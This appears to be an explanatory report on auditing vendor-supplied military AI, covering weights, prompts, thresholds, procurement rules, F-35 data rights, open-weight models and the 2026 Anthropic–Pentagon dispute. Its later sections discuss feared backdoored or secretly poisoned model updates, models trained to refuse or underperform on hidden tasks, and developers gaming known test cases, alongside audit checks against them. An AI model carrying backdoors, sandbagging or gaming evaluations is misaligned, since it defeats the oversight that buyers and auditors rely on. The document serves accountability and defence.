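# Audit rights over military AI from outside vendors: model weights, deployment environments and targeting thresholds

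## The parts of a vendor-supplied military AI system and what an audit right covers

Armed forces increasingly run artificial intelligence (AI) models that private companies train, configure and sometimes host on their own computers. These models pick out vehicles in drone footage, summarise intelligence reports and propose people or objects as targets. An audit right is an entitlement, under a contract or a law, to inspect, test and keep records of such a system, with a remedy if the vendor refuses access or the auditor finds a fault. It is less obvious what the right must cover than it would be for a truck or a radar, because a model's behaviour depends on numbers learned in training, instructions written afterwards, the data it receives and the machines it runs on, and a different organisation may hold each of these. The question became pressing in the United States in 2026, when the Pentagon,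 which now calls itself the War Department, announced agreements to run eight companies' AI on its classified networks.

### From the data feed to the human decision

Suppose an analyst asks a targeting system which vehicles near a river crossing are likely to be rocket launchers. (The example is invented and matches no single product.) The system starts with data feeds. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report on Pentagon contracting, describes the feeds used by Maven, a programme for finding objects of interest in surveillance data. They include satellite and drone images, radar, infrared sensors, mobile-phone locations and social media analysis. The report also notes that image recognition can be nearly perfect on high-quality footage but make more errors on grainy or badly lit pictures. A change of camera can therefore alter the result even if the software stays the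 same.

The images pass to a detection model. Its weights are the learned numbers that, with the model's architecture, determine how it turns inputs into outputs. If the original training data contained no launchers of the relevant type, somebody has to fine-tune the model, which means changing its weights through further training. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the Department of Defense's procedures for testing AI-enabled systems, warns that several training runs on identical inputs may yield different models. An auditor therefore cannot rely on the training data and training procedure to reproduce the model in the field.

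The detector then gives each vehicle a score. The decision threshold is the score above which the system reports a detection or proposes a target. Raising it reduces false alarms but causes the system to miss more launchers. The threshold can be a single number in a settings file, so a technician can change which vehicles reach the analyst's screen without changing any model.

Many newer systems add a large language model that answers the analyst in prose. Its answers depend partly on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's request. A model instructed to list the most likely launchers will produce a shorter list than one instructed to list every possible launcher. The model may also search databases and call other programs, and a single outdated report retrieved at this step can make the answer wrong even when the original detection was correct. The vendor also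 runs a safety stack of filters, classifiers and monitoring around the model, which can block the question or the answer.

A deployment environment consists of the computers, networks, software, data connections and access permissions within which a model runs. Under the Department of Defense manual, testers must consider how compression or conversion affects a model when it moves between platforms, because a network shrunk to fit on a drone is no longer numerically identical to the one that ran in the data centre. American military clouds also have security grades. DISA's *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* lists Impact Level 2 for public information, Levels 4 and 5 for controlled unclassified information, and Level 6 for material up to secret. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* reported a Level 7 for highly restricted data.

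The last part is the operator procedure, which specifies whether the analyst must look at the raw image, how long she has, and who approves the strike. Toh and Ayoub warn that people who verify AI-generated targets may become too willing to accept them.

Control over these parts is scattered, and the usual arrangement looks roughly like this:

| Part | Who usually controls it | What an auditor would ask for |
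|---|---|---|
| Base weights | The model's developer | Exact version; permission to test it or to examine the weights; the developer's own test results |
| Fine-tuning | Developer, integrator or a government team | Training data and settings; test results from before and after |
| System prompt | Vendor or integrator, sometimes the customer | Full text and every past edit |
| Retrieved data and tools | The military for the data, the integrator for the connections | List of sources and their age; permissions; a log of what the model retrieved for a given answer |
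| Safety stack | The vendor | Filter rules; logs of blocked requests; a test with the filters switched off |
| Deployment environment | Whoever runs the computers | Software versions; access lists; evidence that the running model is the tested one |
| Decision threshold | Integrator for the default, military users for later changes | Value in force; who changed it and when; error rates at nearby values |
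| Operator procedure | The armed force | Written orders; training; how often and how fast operators reject a proposal |

An integrator is a contractor that builds other companies' models into a platform it supplies to the military. It may own the parts in the middle rows of the table but have no power over the part in the first row. The military is responsible for the last row, so an audit clause that applies only to the vendor would leave out the stage at which a person decides.

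### Outputs, weights and paperwork

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of audit access, using terms that most of the field uses. Black-box access lets auditors send inputs and read outputs without seeing the weights. White-box access lets them inspect the weights and internal computations, run experiments on them and fine-tune the model. Outside-the-box access covers source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the developer's internal findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party audits of the companies that build the most advanced models, adds incident reports, decision logs, meeting notes and interviews with staff.

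None of these kinds of access permits everything the others do. With black-box access, an auditor can run a test set and try attacks by hand. White-box access also permits attacks guided by gradients, which are calculations of how a small change to the input would shift the output, and lets the auditor fine-tune the model to bring out dormant capabilities. In Casper and colleagues' comparison, neither permits an evaluation of the training data. The auditor needs the developer's files for that, but cannot test the model with the files alone.

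Researchers disagree about how much black-box access is worth. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends it as the minimum for an informative audit because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system, works whatever the model's inner design, and gives results that reflect how the system would behave in practice. That last claim holds only if the tester queries the system as fielded, since the vendor's commercial service would have different prompts and filters. Casper and colleagues object that there are too many possible inputs to test, and that a developer who knows the test cases can correct the outputs on those cases without fixing the flaw. They also point out that a black-box tester cannot study an input or output filter separately from the rest of the system. If the targeting system refuses to answer a question about launchers, the tester cannot tell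 whether the weights or the filter produced the refusal, and the vendor may change the filter the next day.

The two papers are compatible, since one sets a minimum and the other argues for going beyond it. Buyers usually get only the minimum because vendors fear theft. The developer of a closed model does not publish its weights, which are among the developer's most valuable property. Casper and colleagues describe a compromise, "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any analysis on the weights through an intermediary system but cannot copy them. The risk of theft does not arise with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone, or any licensee, can download, though the training data may still be secret.

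### What the right has to contain

An audit right settles little until the parties agree on its scope. The scope set out in the Department of Defense manual is ambitious. Testers are to work with the programme manager so that contracts secure access to the developer's configuration-management network and computing environment, its training and validation data, its model architectures and trained parameters (the weights), and its training settings. The manual binds only officials, so the vendor has no duty to provide this access until a signed contract requires it. As issued in December 2024, the manual also does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, pending test procedures for them, so it excludes the language model in the example above.

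*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes auditing more often where things change faster. Auditors would review governance and security in depth once or twice a year, reassess the system after each training run or release, and use continuous automated monitoring for configuration and day-to-day behaviour. A right to one acceptance test before delivery would miss nearly everything that the reassessments and monitoring would cover.

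An audit right therefore also includes notice of changes. Under the same proposal, an audit finding would apply only to a stated model version, safety configuration and deployment route. It would lapse on a material change, which the company would announce beforehand. According to the paper, there is no agreement yet on what counts as material. A military contract could avoid some of that dispute by listing the changes that count, such as new weights, an edited system prompt or a moved threshold.

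A configuration record lists the model version, prompts, filters, data connections and thresholds in force at a given date and time. Without one, an investigator examining a strike three months later can test the system only as it is at the time of the investigation. The contract has to specify who keeps the configuration records and the logs of individual queries, and for how long.

An auditor's independence depends on its financial ties and on keeping tests secret from the vendor. *Frontier AI Auditing* would bar individual auditors from holding a direct financial stake in the companies they assess and, at its higher levels of assurance, would have someone other than the audited company pay for the audit. Pentagon testers are to keep an independent dataset that the developer never sees, and *Frontier AI Auditing* would run tests in an environment that the vendor cannot watch or influence.

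Of the elements of an audit right, the remedy is the easiest for a contract to leave vague. *Frontier AI Auditing* borrows a rule from financial auditing under which the auditor draws an adverse inference when a company refuses access without good reason. That helps a buyer, but only the contract can attach a consequence, such as withheld payment or a duty to restore an earlier version. Procurement law already provides a remedy for inaccurate pricing data. Toh and Ayoub describe a 1962 statute that lets the government claim a price adjustment if a contractor's certified cost data turn out to be wrong, but that remedy covers what the government paid, not how the product behaves. A contract could also let the buyer stop using the system, but that right is of little use to a commander who has no substitute.

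*Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, with what it calls very high uncertainty, that an audit at the lowest of its four assurance levels would cost $300,000 to $600,000 per engagement. The second level, at which auditors confirm that the model they examined is the one in use, might cost $1 million or more, and the top two several million dollars a year. The paper judges the third level very difficult at present and the fourth infeasible. These estimates cover only developers of closed frontier models, so an integrator's prompts, data connections and thresholds would need a separate audit.

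### Who holds the right

The programme office runs the purchase, negotiates the contract and is closest to the vendor. It also wants the system delivered. Its ability to check vendors is uneven. Toh and Ayoub cite a 2022 review by the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, which found that contractors left basic details of their algorithms out of the unit's questionnaires. The review also found that the Defense Department lacked the people and tools to check, and so depended on vendors to monitor themselves.

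Military testers answer to a different chain of command, but they depend on the programme manager for access. Under the manual, the programme manager must make the trained models and data rights available to them. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sits above the services' test agencies, and the Director's office oversees the testing of 268 weapons systems. Toh and Ayoub report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth halved the office's staff and ended its contractor support.

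An inspector general investigates the department from inside. In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general found that officials running an Army headset programme worth up to $22 billion had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers could comfortably use the device in battle. That kind of audit exposes the buyer's failures, which a clause on auditing the vendor would not cover. The legislature's auditor, who in the United States is the Comptroller General, examines records for Congress. An outside body, such as an accredited testing firm, may have the most technical skill, but it cannot work on a classified network without security clearances and an invitation.

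An audit right granted to one of these bodies does not extend to the others. For example, a contract that opens the vendor's files to the Comptroller General does not allow the test agency to query the model, and a tester's access to the weights does not give Congress any documents.

### Two contracting routes

The type of contract the Pentagon uses determines which of these rights exist by default. Standard procurement contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's general purchasing rules. Other transaction agreements are defence contracts outside those rules, and the parties negotiate most of the terms.

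Under the standard rules, an agency's rights also depend on how it buys the AI. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman explains that a fully negotiated contract gives an agency the most room to write its own terms on data and transparency, but that agencies avoid this procedure for AI because it is slow. More often they buy AI as a commercial product. They then start from the vendor's ordinary terms and can get wider rights only if the vendor agrees, often for more money. An agency that adds an AI feature to an existing software licence generally accepts the terms of that licence.

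Even the standard audit clause for negotiated contracts, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Audit and Records-Negotiation* (2020), is about money. It defines "records" broadly enough to include computer data of any type, but the contracting officer's right to examine costs covers records sufficient to reflect the costs claimed. That right applies to contracts whose price depends on costs or hours worked, which excludes a fixed-price software subscription. The statutory power to inspect a contractor's plant, in the U.S. Code's *Examination of records of contractor*, has the same limit. Commercial purchases have a separate clause on the Comptroller General's access to records. According to a 2009 rule notice reproduced on Wifcon, a website on federal contracting, the negotiated-contract clause also allowed audits of subcontractors and the commercial clause did not. That difference matters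 when the company that trained the model is a subcontractor to an integrator.

Other transactions come with fewer preset terms. The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* requires agreements worth more than $5 million to let the Comptroller General examine the records of any party or participant. The requirement does not apply to a company that has signed no other agreement giving the government audit access in the preceding year, as is true of many of the newcomers this route is meant to attract. Officials can also waive it if they notify Congress first, and the access ends three years after the final payment. The clause covers only records and gives no one a right to test a model. The parties must negotiate everything else, including access to weights.

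The Pentagon is moving towards the purchasing routes with the fewest default rights. Hegseth has ordered it to buy software either through other transactions or through a procedure that treats every product as commercial, Toh and Ayoub report, and spending on other transactions rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. Tillipman concludes that the government is failing to secure adequate audit rights through commercial purchasing. Buying quickly has military value, and a flexible agreement could in principle contain a better audit clause than any standard form. But the department bargains over these terms early. If the government held a competition for the prototype and the participants completed the prototype, the department can award them the production contract without another competition. By then units may have come to rely on the system, and an inspection right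 missing from the prototype agreement will be expensive to add.

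## Rights to inspect what was bought: F-35 technical data and open-weight models

The F-35 fighter is a well-documented case of a military buyer trying to recover rights it left out of the original deal. Lockheed Martin builds the aircraft for the US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps. Early in the programme, the Pentagon decided not to obtain the fighter's technical data, which includes engineering drawings, maintenance manuals and other records that define the design and let people build, operate or repair it. Military Times recounted this decision under the heading "acquisition malpractice".

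### What the Pentagon could not do with its own aircraft

In 2014 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, urged the F-35 programme to write an intellectual property strategy, a plan for the data and rights a programme will need over a system's life. The programme released one in July 2025, according to GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025). Earlier, in March 2023, the fleet could fly at least one of its assigned missions only about 55 per cent of the time, and more than 10,000 components were waiting for repair, according to GAO's *F-35 Aircraft* (2023). Government depots could repair 44 of the 68 core components, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, and the Pentagon did not expect them to be able to repair all 68 until 2027.

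Besides missing data, GAO cited a shortage of training, low priority for depot funding and heavy reliance on contractors as causes. But the reliance on contractors is partly a data problem, because Lockheed Martin, the engine maker Pratt & Whitney and their subcontractors own much of the technical data.

Military maintainers told GAO that they could not repair corrosion on the F-35 without contractor support because they lacked the technical data. There were too few contractors, so repairs took longer. The equipment that squadrons use to service the jets is also proprietary and often breaks, and Military Times reported that waiting for a contractor to fix it can take months.

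The F-35 programme had trouble checking its data as well as using it. Lockheed Martin delivers fixed copies of documents from its own computer systems, and one official told GAO that these are often out of date by the time the government reviews them. The programme pays for access to the contractor's systems to see the current versions. A military customer that queries an AI model on the vendor's servers is in a similar position, because its own files describe an earlier version of a product that the vendor maintains.

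The third loss was competition. GAO uses "vendor lock" to describe a programme that must keep buying from one supplier because it lacks the data to hire another. When the Pentagon asked more than 200 of its programmes about this, half reported gaps in data or rights that made it harder to buy competitively and do maintenance in-house. Nearly half said the price contractors proposed for the missing data or rights was not fair and reasonable.

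The F-35 programme has since tried to buy technical data piece by piece. In March 2025 it was still acquiring an illustrated parts breakdown, a document that shows how the components fit together. Defense Daily reported that the programme office was working with Lockheed Martin on data-rights language for up to 375 aircraft in three later production lots. The military services are supposed to take over management of the aircraft's upkeep by October 2027, but by March 2026 the Pentagon was aiming to complete most of the handovers by the end of 2028. GAO was still recommending plans for the risk that the programme would not get access to technical data in a later report, when the United States was operating more than 800 F-35s.

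Other programmes did better by bargaining while they still had something to offer. When the Army wanted a new gun system for its Stryker armoured vehicle, it rated bidders higher if they offered wider data rights. It obtained a complete technical package for the gun and its integration with the vehicle. It had no such package for the vehicle itself, and in 2024 it signed a five-year support contract with the original manufacturer, without competition, for about $534 million.

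GAO chose its five programmes partly because they had known data-rights problems, so they do not represent all weapons purchases. Officials also told GAO that asking for more data than a programme needs raises the price and can deter contractors from bidding. The lesson about when to ask is firmer, because officials across the department agreed that the options shrink once production ends.

### The categories of rights

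A defence contractor normally keeps ownership of what it designs, and the Pentagon receives a non-exclusive licence. The scope of the licence depends mainly on who paid for development. The Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's additions to the general purchasing rules, uses the categories below. The last column applies them to an AI model whose files the government holds.

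| Category | When it usually applies | What the government may do | Effect on an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | The government paid for all the development | Use, change and disclose the material for any purpose | Any outside auditor may examine it |
| Government-purpose rights | Government and contractor shared the cost | Use it freely inside government and pass it to others for government work, but not for commercial use | An outside auditor may examine it on the government's behalf |
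| Limited rights (technical data) | The contractor paid | Use it internally, with tight limits on disclosure and none of it for manufacture | Government testers may study it; an outside firm usually needs the contractor's permission |
| Restricted rights (non-commercial software) | The contractor paid | Run it on a limited number of computers, keep backups and modify it under conditions | Much the same as for limited rights |
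| Commercial licence | The vendor sells the product to the public | Whatever the vendor's ordinary terms allow, plus anything the parties negotiate | Depends on the terms, which may forbid reverse engineering |

By statute, the Pentagon has unlimited rights in data necessary for operation, maintenance, installation and training, even when the contractor paid for the development. The statute makes an exception for "detailed manufacturing or process data", but contractors and officials disagree about what that exception covers. Pentagon specialists told GAO that such data is often necessary for maintenance, so the same drawing can fall under both the rule and the exception. GAO has asked Congress to resolve the ambiguity.

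Most AI models reach the military as commercial products. For these products, DFARS has traditionally directed officials to accept the licence a vendor offers its other customers, unless it conflicts with federal procurement law or fails to meet the user's needs. It has also protected vendors from having to supply technical information that they do not customarily give the public, except for information about modifications made at the government's expense. This policy has a reasonable purpose, since a company that developed a word processor with its own money for millions of customers would probably not sell it to the Pentagon if it had to surrender the source code. But under the same policy, a company selling a model that proposes targets need not open the model's weights or training records to the military if it does not open them to anyone else.

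### Software, data or neither

Weights do not fit easily into the DFARS categories of computer software and technical data. Computer software covers programs, source code, algorithms, formulae and related material from which someone could recreate the software, but not databases. Technical data is recorded scientific or technical information, excluding software. A weights file looks like part of the software because the program that reads it can detect nothing without it. But the file contains a long table of numbers and no instructions, so a lawyer could also call it a database and treat it as technical data.

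Whether weights are classed as technical data or software could decide a dispute. If they are technical data, the government can argue that it needs them to operate or maintain the system and so has unlimited rights in them, whoever paid for the training. The vendor would reply that weights are software, or that they are manufacturing or process data. The second argument seems weaker for the weights than for the training recipe, which is much closer to a manufacturing process. If weights count as commercial software, the vendor's licence governs.

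American copyright law protects human authorship, but a training program computes a model's weights, so developers have good reason to rely on secrecy and contract terms rather than copyright. A trade secret loses its protection once it becomes public, which helps explain why a developer may resist even a narrow inspection that a maker of aircraft parts would tolerate.

In August 2025 the Pentagon published a guide to intellectual property in AI programmes. Trope, in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, a legal analysis for military suppliers, explains that the Pentagon wants licences broad enough to use, maintain, repair and upgrade an AI system throughout its life. He warns that rights in operation and maintenance data do not usually extend to upgrades. That distinction is hard to apply to a model. Suppose an enemy repaints its rocket launchers and a model trained to detect them starts to miss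 them. Fine-tuning the model on new pictures might count as maintenance, since it restores the old performance, or as an upgrade, since it produces new weights. Unless the contract specifies which, the government cannot be sure whether it may do the work itself or hire another company to do it.

Supplying the data for fine-tuning does not by itself make the government the owner of the resulting weights. Under the usual rules the contractor would keep ownership and the government would receive a licence whose breadth depends on who funded the work. DFARS applies this funding test to the smallest part that can practicably be separated from the rest, so the government's rights can depend on the fine-tuning method. Some methods leave the original weights unchanged and store the changes in a small separate file called an adapter. If the government paid for the adapter, it has a strong claim to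 broad rights in that file. Other methods alter the original weights throughout, so there may be no separable part that the government can claim to have funded.

An adapter only modifies a base model, so broad rights in the adapter are of little use without the base model. The Army has a similar problem with the Stryker, since it holds full documentation for the gun but depends on one company for the vehicle. The contract must therefore specify whether the government receives a complete working copy of the fine-tuned model, and whether the vendor may keep its own copy or reuse the changes for other customers. If the model was fine-tuned on sensitive surveillance images, the vendor's copy also raises a security concern, because a model can retain traces of its training data.

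A licence to use a model lets the customer run it or send it questions. Before the customer can examine the model, someone must also deliver the files or open a system where testers can study them, and the licence must permit the study. Defence contracts treat delivery and rights separately. A programme orders technical data by listing each item as a deliverable, so the government may have generous rights in a document it never receives. If the model runs only on the vendor's servers, the government holds no weights to examine, whatever rights category they fall into.

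The Navy reached a compromise on technical data for its F/A-18 fighter that could also suit closed models. When it bought its last F/A-18s, it negotiated a full technical package with three levels of access. The government can share some of the data freely. It may give other data to a competitor if the manufacturer first declines to do certain work. The most sensitive part consists of 20 system specifications, which a small number of officials can ask to view when needed. A contract could treat model weights like those specifications and let a few cleared testers examine them at the vendor's premises. The testers would also need permission to run experiments on the weights, because they would learn almost nothing from reading them.

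### Right to repair in the 2027 defence bill

In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee added a "right to repair" amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the annual defence policy bill. According to Federal News Network's *HASC advances right to repair proposal, industry pushes back* (2026), the amendment would by default give the Pentagon government-purpose rights in any technical data, software and software documentation delivered under future contracts, unless the contractor shows that it needs tighter restrictions. The contractor would have to list each protected item and supply evidence that private money paid for its development.

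The law already requires contractors to justify restrictions in writing and lets the Pentagon challenge them. The amendment would add a penalty for missing paperwork, which could make a difference. The F/A-18 programme samples 5 per cent of the documents in each delivery, and its officials told GAO that they reject 80 per cent of deliveries because the contractor has marked the restrictions improperly.

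Mike Rogers, the committee's Republican chairman, opposed the amendment. He argued it would force companies to choose between protecting their intellectual property and working with the Pentagon, and that those that kept working with it would charge more. He preferred Section 842 of his own draft, which would create a mediation process for disputes. Sara Jacobs, a Democrat, called that section "a loophole with a help desk" because companies could claim almost anything as a trade secret. She said the government would pay a fair price for the data. She also said GAO had looked for a case of the government compromising a contractor's intellectual property and found none.

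Rogers's warning applies more strongly to AI than to aircraft parts. A large AI developer earns most of its money outside defence, so it can afford to refuse a defence contract, and a leaked weights file would give away its product. The clean record that Jacobs cited concerns other kinds of intellectual property, so it offers such a company limited reassurance. *Decoding the Right-to-Repair Debate* (Jovovic, 2026) describes industry as afraid of losing both revenue and control. A higher price can make up for lost maintenance income, but only secure handling of the weights reduces the risk of theft.

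Even the House version of the amendment would do little to help audit a closed model. It applies to software that a contractor delivers, and a company that hosts its own model doesn't deliver the weights. A developer that trained its model with private money could also document that fact and keep its restrictions. The amendment would more likely help audits of what integrators build with government money, such as data connections and fine-tuned detectors. A hosted model would need a separate disclosure clause, like those that officials and legislators proposed in 2025 and 2026.

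The amendment may not become law. The House committee approved the whole bill 44 to 12, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Approves $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA With ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. It also asked the Pentagon to identify the critical F-35 data rights and estimate the cost of buying them. The Senate committee adopted a repair provision too and approved its bill 18 to 9, according to Defense Daily's *SASC Approves $1.14 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA With ‘Right to Repair’ Reform*. But Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that, during the final negotiations, Rogers cast doubt on whether major repair reforms would reach the final bill. Negotiators had removed similar language from the 2026 bill after industry groups spent tens of millions of dollars lobbying against it.

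The question was still open in early December 2026. Jewish Insider's *Senate Democrats to present proposal to end Iran war funding* (2026) reported that lawmakers expected to attach the defence bill to a stopgap funding measure. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill* (Richman, 2026) reported that on 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, started the procedure for a combined package and said its text might come out over the weekend. In that account, a dispute over money for the war with Iran, not over repair, was holding up the defence bill.

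### Buying models with open weights

The Pentagon can also avoid much of this bargaining by choosing open-weight models. Its May 2026 agreements for AI on classified networks included ones with Nvidia, the chip maker, which publishes the weights of its Nemotron models, and Reflection AI, an American start-up that aims to build advanced open-weight models.

The government can copy an open-weight model onto its own computers and test it there without asking anyone, including through white-box experiments that the developer never sees. It can keep the version it tested for as long as the licence allows, and the developer cannot alter that copy remotely. It can also hire a different integrator to run the same model, which weakens the vendor lock-in that troubled the F-35 programme. A downloaded weights file is the whole working model and every copy is exact, whereas F-35 documents go out of date.

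That access covers only the file the developer published. A supplier may fine-tune an open model for a military customer and keep the new weights to itself, and an integrator may add prompts, filters and thresholds that nobody outside the company has seen. An agreement with a company known for open models therefore does not guarantee that the system on the classified network is open. The contract still has to require delivery of the fine-tuned weights and any added prompts, filters and thresholds.

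The developer of an open-weight model may still withhold the training data. Without it, an auditor cannot easily tell whether the test questions were in the training set, which would inflate the score, or whether somebody planted examples that make the model misbehave on a particular signal. The training data and recipe correspond to the manufacturing data that the repair statute excludes, because without them the government can run and modify the finished model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Some developers publish much of their training data and others publish none, so a buyer who cares about the data's origin has to ask for more than open weights.

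Researchers also understand weights poorly. A mechanic with the right drawing can see which bolt holds a panel in place, but a weights file has no entry labelled "rocket launcher", and a single number usually contributes to many different outputs. Testers can measure how the model behaves and trace parts of its computation, but they cannot certify from the file that the model will never mistake a lorry for a launcher. Open weights make more experiments possible, but someone still has to employ people who can run them.

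Publishing a model's weights also gives them to adversaries, who can use them to find images that fool the detector. Attacks developed on one version of a model often work on a fine-tuned version too. Keeping the weights closed makes such attacks harder to develop but does not prevent them, because an adversary can sometimes develop an attack on a similar model and transfer it. A military that fine-tunes an open model has good reason to keep the modified weights secret from everyone except its auditors.

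An open licence also usually comes without a warranty, so the developer may have no duty to correct a fault that testers find. The government can fix the model itself or pay somebody else to do so, options the F-35 maintainers did not have with corrosion, but it bears the cost.

The most practical objection to open-weight models is performance. The strongest general-purpose models have usually been closed, and many of the strongest open ones come from Chinese developers, which narrows the choice for an American military buyer. How much this matters depends on the job. An open model may find vehicles in drone footage as well as a closed one, especially after fine-tuning on the military's own images. An analyst who needs to reconcile hundreds of conflicting intelligence reports may notice the difference immediately. The Pentagon can measure the gap by running both models on the same secret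 test set, if the closed model vendor's contract allows it.

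## The Anthropic dispute: can a vendor change a model after delivery?

In March 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, from its supply chain, partly because it feared the company might switch Claude off or alter it after delivery. An auditor with the right access could check much of that claim, but when the dispute reached a California court, the evidence consisted of memoranda and sworn declarations.

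### From a usage policy to two lawsuits

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a group of models for national security customers, through platforms owned by Anthropic's partners. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the usage policy for this work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction before Claude could join GenAI.mil, a departmental AI platform.

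On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made this demand a general rule when he told officials, in a memorandum on AI strategy, to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract through which the department buys AI services. Such a term lets the government use a product for any purpose the law allows, even one the vendor's usage policy prohibits. But this permission does not entitle the buyer to inspect the model, and it cannot make the model perform a task that its training leads it to refuse.

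Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) explains why. Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI, since the government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a powerful model could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he thought current models were not reliable enough to run them, although such weapons might eventually prove vital. He said the department had not accepted an offer of joint research on the problem.

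Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The government later conceded that this order had no statutory basis. OpenAI, a rival developer, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February.

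The formal designations followed on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both on 9 March. It took the designation under section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code to the federal trial court in northern California, and the one under section 4713 of title 41 to the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit). The California court blocked the government's actions on 26 March while the case continued, but the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the title 41 designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit judges weighed a financial risk to one company against judicial management of how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

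### What the Pentagon feared

The technical case for the California designation rested on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable its technology or alter the model's behaviour during an operation if it felt someone had crossed its red lines. He also warned that Claude could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, a problem he called drift, and that the department would be operating a black box that might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

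Two episodes contributed to Michael's distrust. At a meeting in December 2025, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. Later, an Anthropic executive speaking to another software vendor questioned a use of Claude during a military operation. Anthropic told the department before the designation that it did not object to that use, and the California court found no sign that the company had tried to stop it. Even if Michael's account of the meeting is accurate, a duty to call is a contractual restriction. Whether Claude would stop working if a commander did not call is a separate technical question that an engineer could answer.

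The government's account of the danger changed. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael said that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from model updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers wrote that real-time access to a deployed model was not the department's "true concern". They now feared that Anthropic would deliver a new version that it had secretly poisoned, meaning trained to misbehave.

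### Anthropic's sworn account

Anthropic replied with declarations from its chief science officer and from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. They said that the company hands a model to the department or to a prime contractor and has no further part in running it. Once deployed, the model is static, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what the military asks it. Anthropic cannot patch Claude like ordinary software and has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. The department and outside cloud providers test each replacement before the department approves it. They give the model realistic prompts and compare its answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these tests.

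Claude Gov includes one monitoring tool, which records a risk score for each prompt. According to the declarations, Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the tool cannot block an answer or change the model's behaviour.

The California court treated this account as undisputed because the government offered no evidence against it. That was enough to decide the lawsuit, but an auditor would want more evidence, since a government may leave a technical statement unanswered either because it is true or because nobody has examined the servers. Michael's second declaration mentioned an audit of the department's existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, but the government did not claim in court that the audit had found anything.

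### The evidence that would settle each claim

The table sets each feared action beside Anthropic's answer and the records or tests that would confirm or refute it.

| What the vendor might do | Anthropic's sworn answer | Evidence to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off access during an operation | It has no means of shutting down a deployed model | Network design; administrator accounts; a trial with all outside connections cut |
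| Alter the model in use | The model is static | Signed model files; the same prompts run at delivery and later |
| Push a harmful update | The department tests and approves every new model | Update logs kept by the host; tests before and after each replacement |
| Watch how the military uses the model | It cannot see prompts or risk scores | Records of outgoing traffic; access rights to the score log |
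| Train the model to refuse or do worse at some tasks | Testing before deployment covers realistic uses | Refusal and error rates on secret tasks, compared with other models; experiments on the weights |

A remote switch is the easiest of these to look for, because the auditor can check connections and permissions without understanding the weights. The auditor would trace every route out of the network and list everyone who can administer the servers. Even a route with an innocent purpose can give the vendor an unintended off switch. For example, a program might stop working whenever it can't reach a licence server. The auditor could also run a test copy with all outside connections cut, and set its clock forward to expose any expiry date. If the copy keeps answering, Anthropic's claim holds for that configuration.

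Most of this evidence belongs to whoever hosts the model. If an audit clause bound only Anthropic, the department would get the company's statement that it has no access, but not the firewall rules and account lists that would prove it. The host may also have a financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) discloses that Google and Amazon Web Services, which both sell cloud computing, each own at least 10 per cent of the company's stock. If either of them hosts a military copy of Claude, the department should have somebody else repeat the host's tests.

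Signing the weights file could guard against unapproved changes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if even one number in the file does. After testing a model, the department could sign the hash of its weights with a secret key and set the servers to reject any file without a valid signature. Anthropic says the department approves every update, and this check would let the department enforce that itself. A valid signature would show that the weights haven't changed since the tests, but not that the tests were good. It also wouldn't cover the system prompt or filters unless someone signed those too.

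Michael's worry about drift requires two tests. A tester can check whether the model has changed by repeating the original prompts with random variation switched off and comparing the answers. Checking whether the world has changed, as when an enemy repaints its rocket launchers, requires new test material. Anthropic's statement that a deployed model cannot degrade on its own is a good answer to the concern about the model changing, but it doesn't address changes in the world, which would affect any vendor's model.

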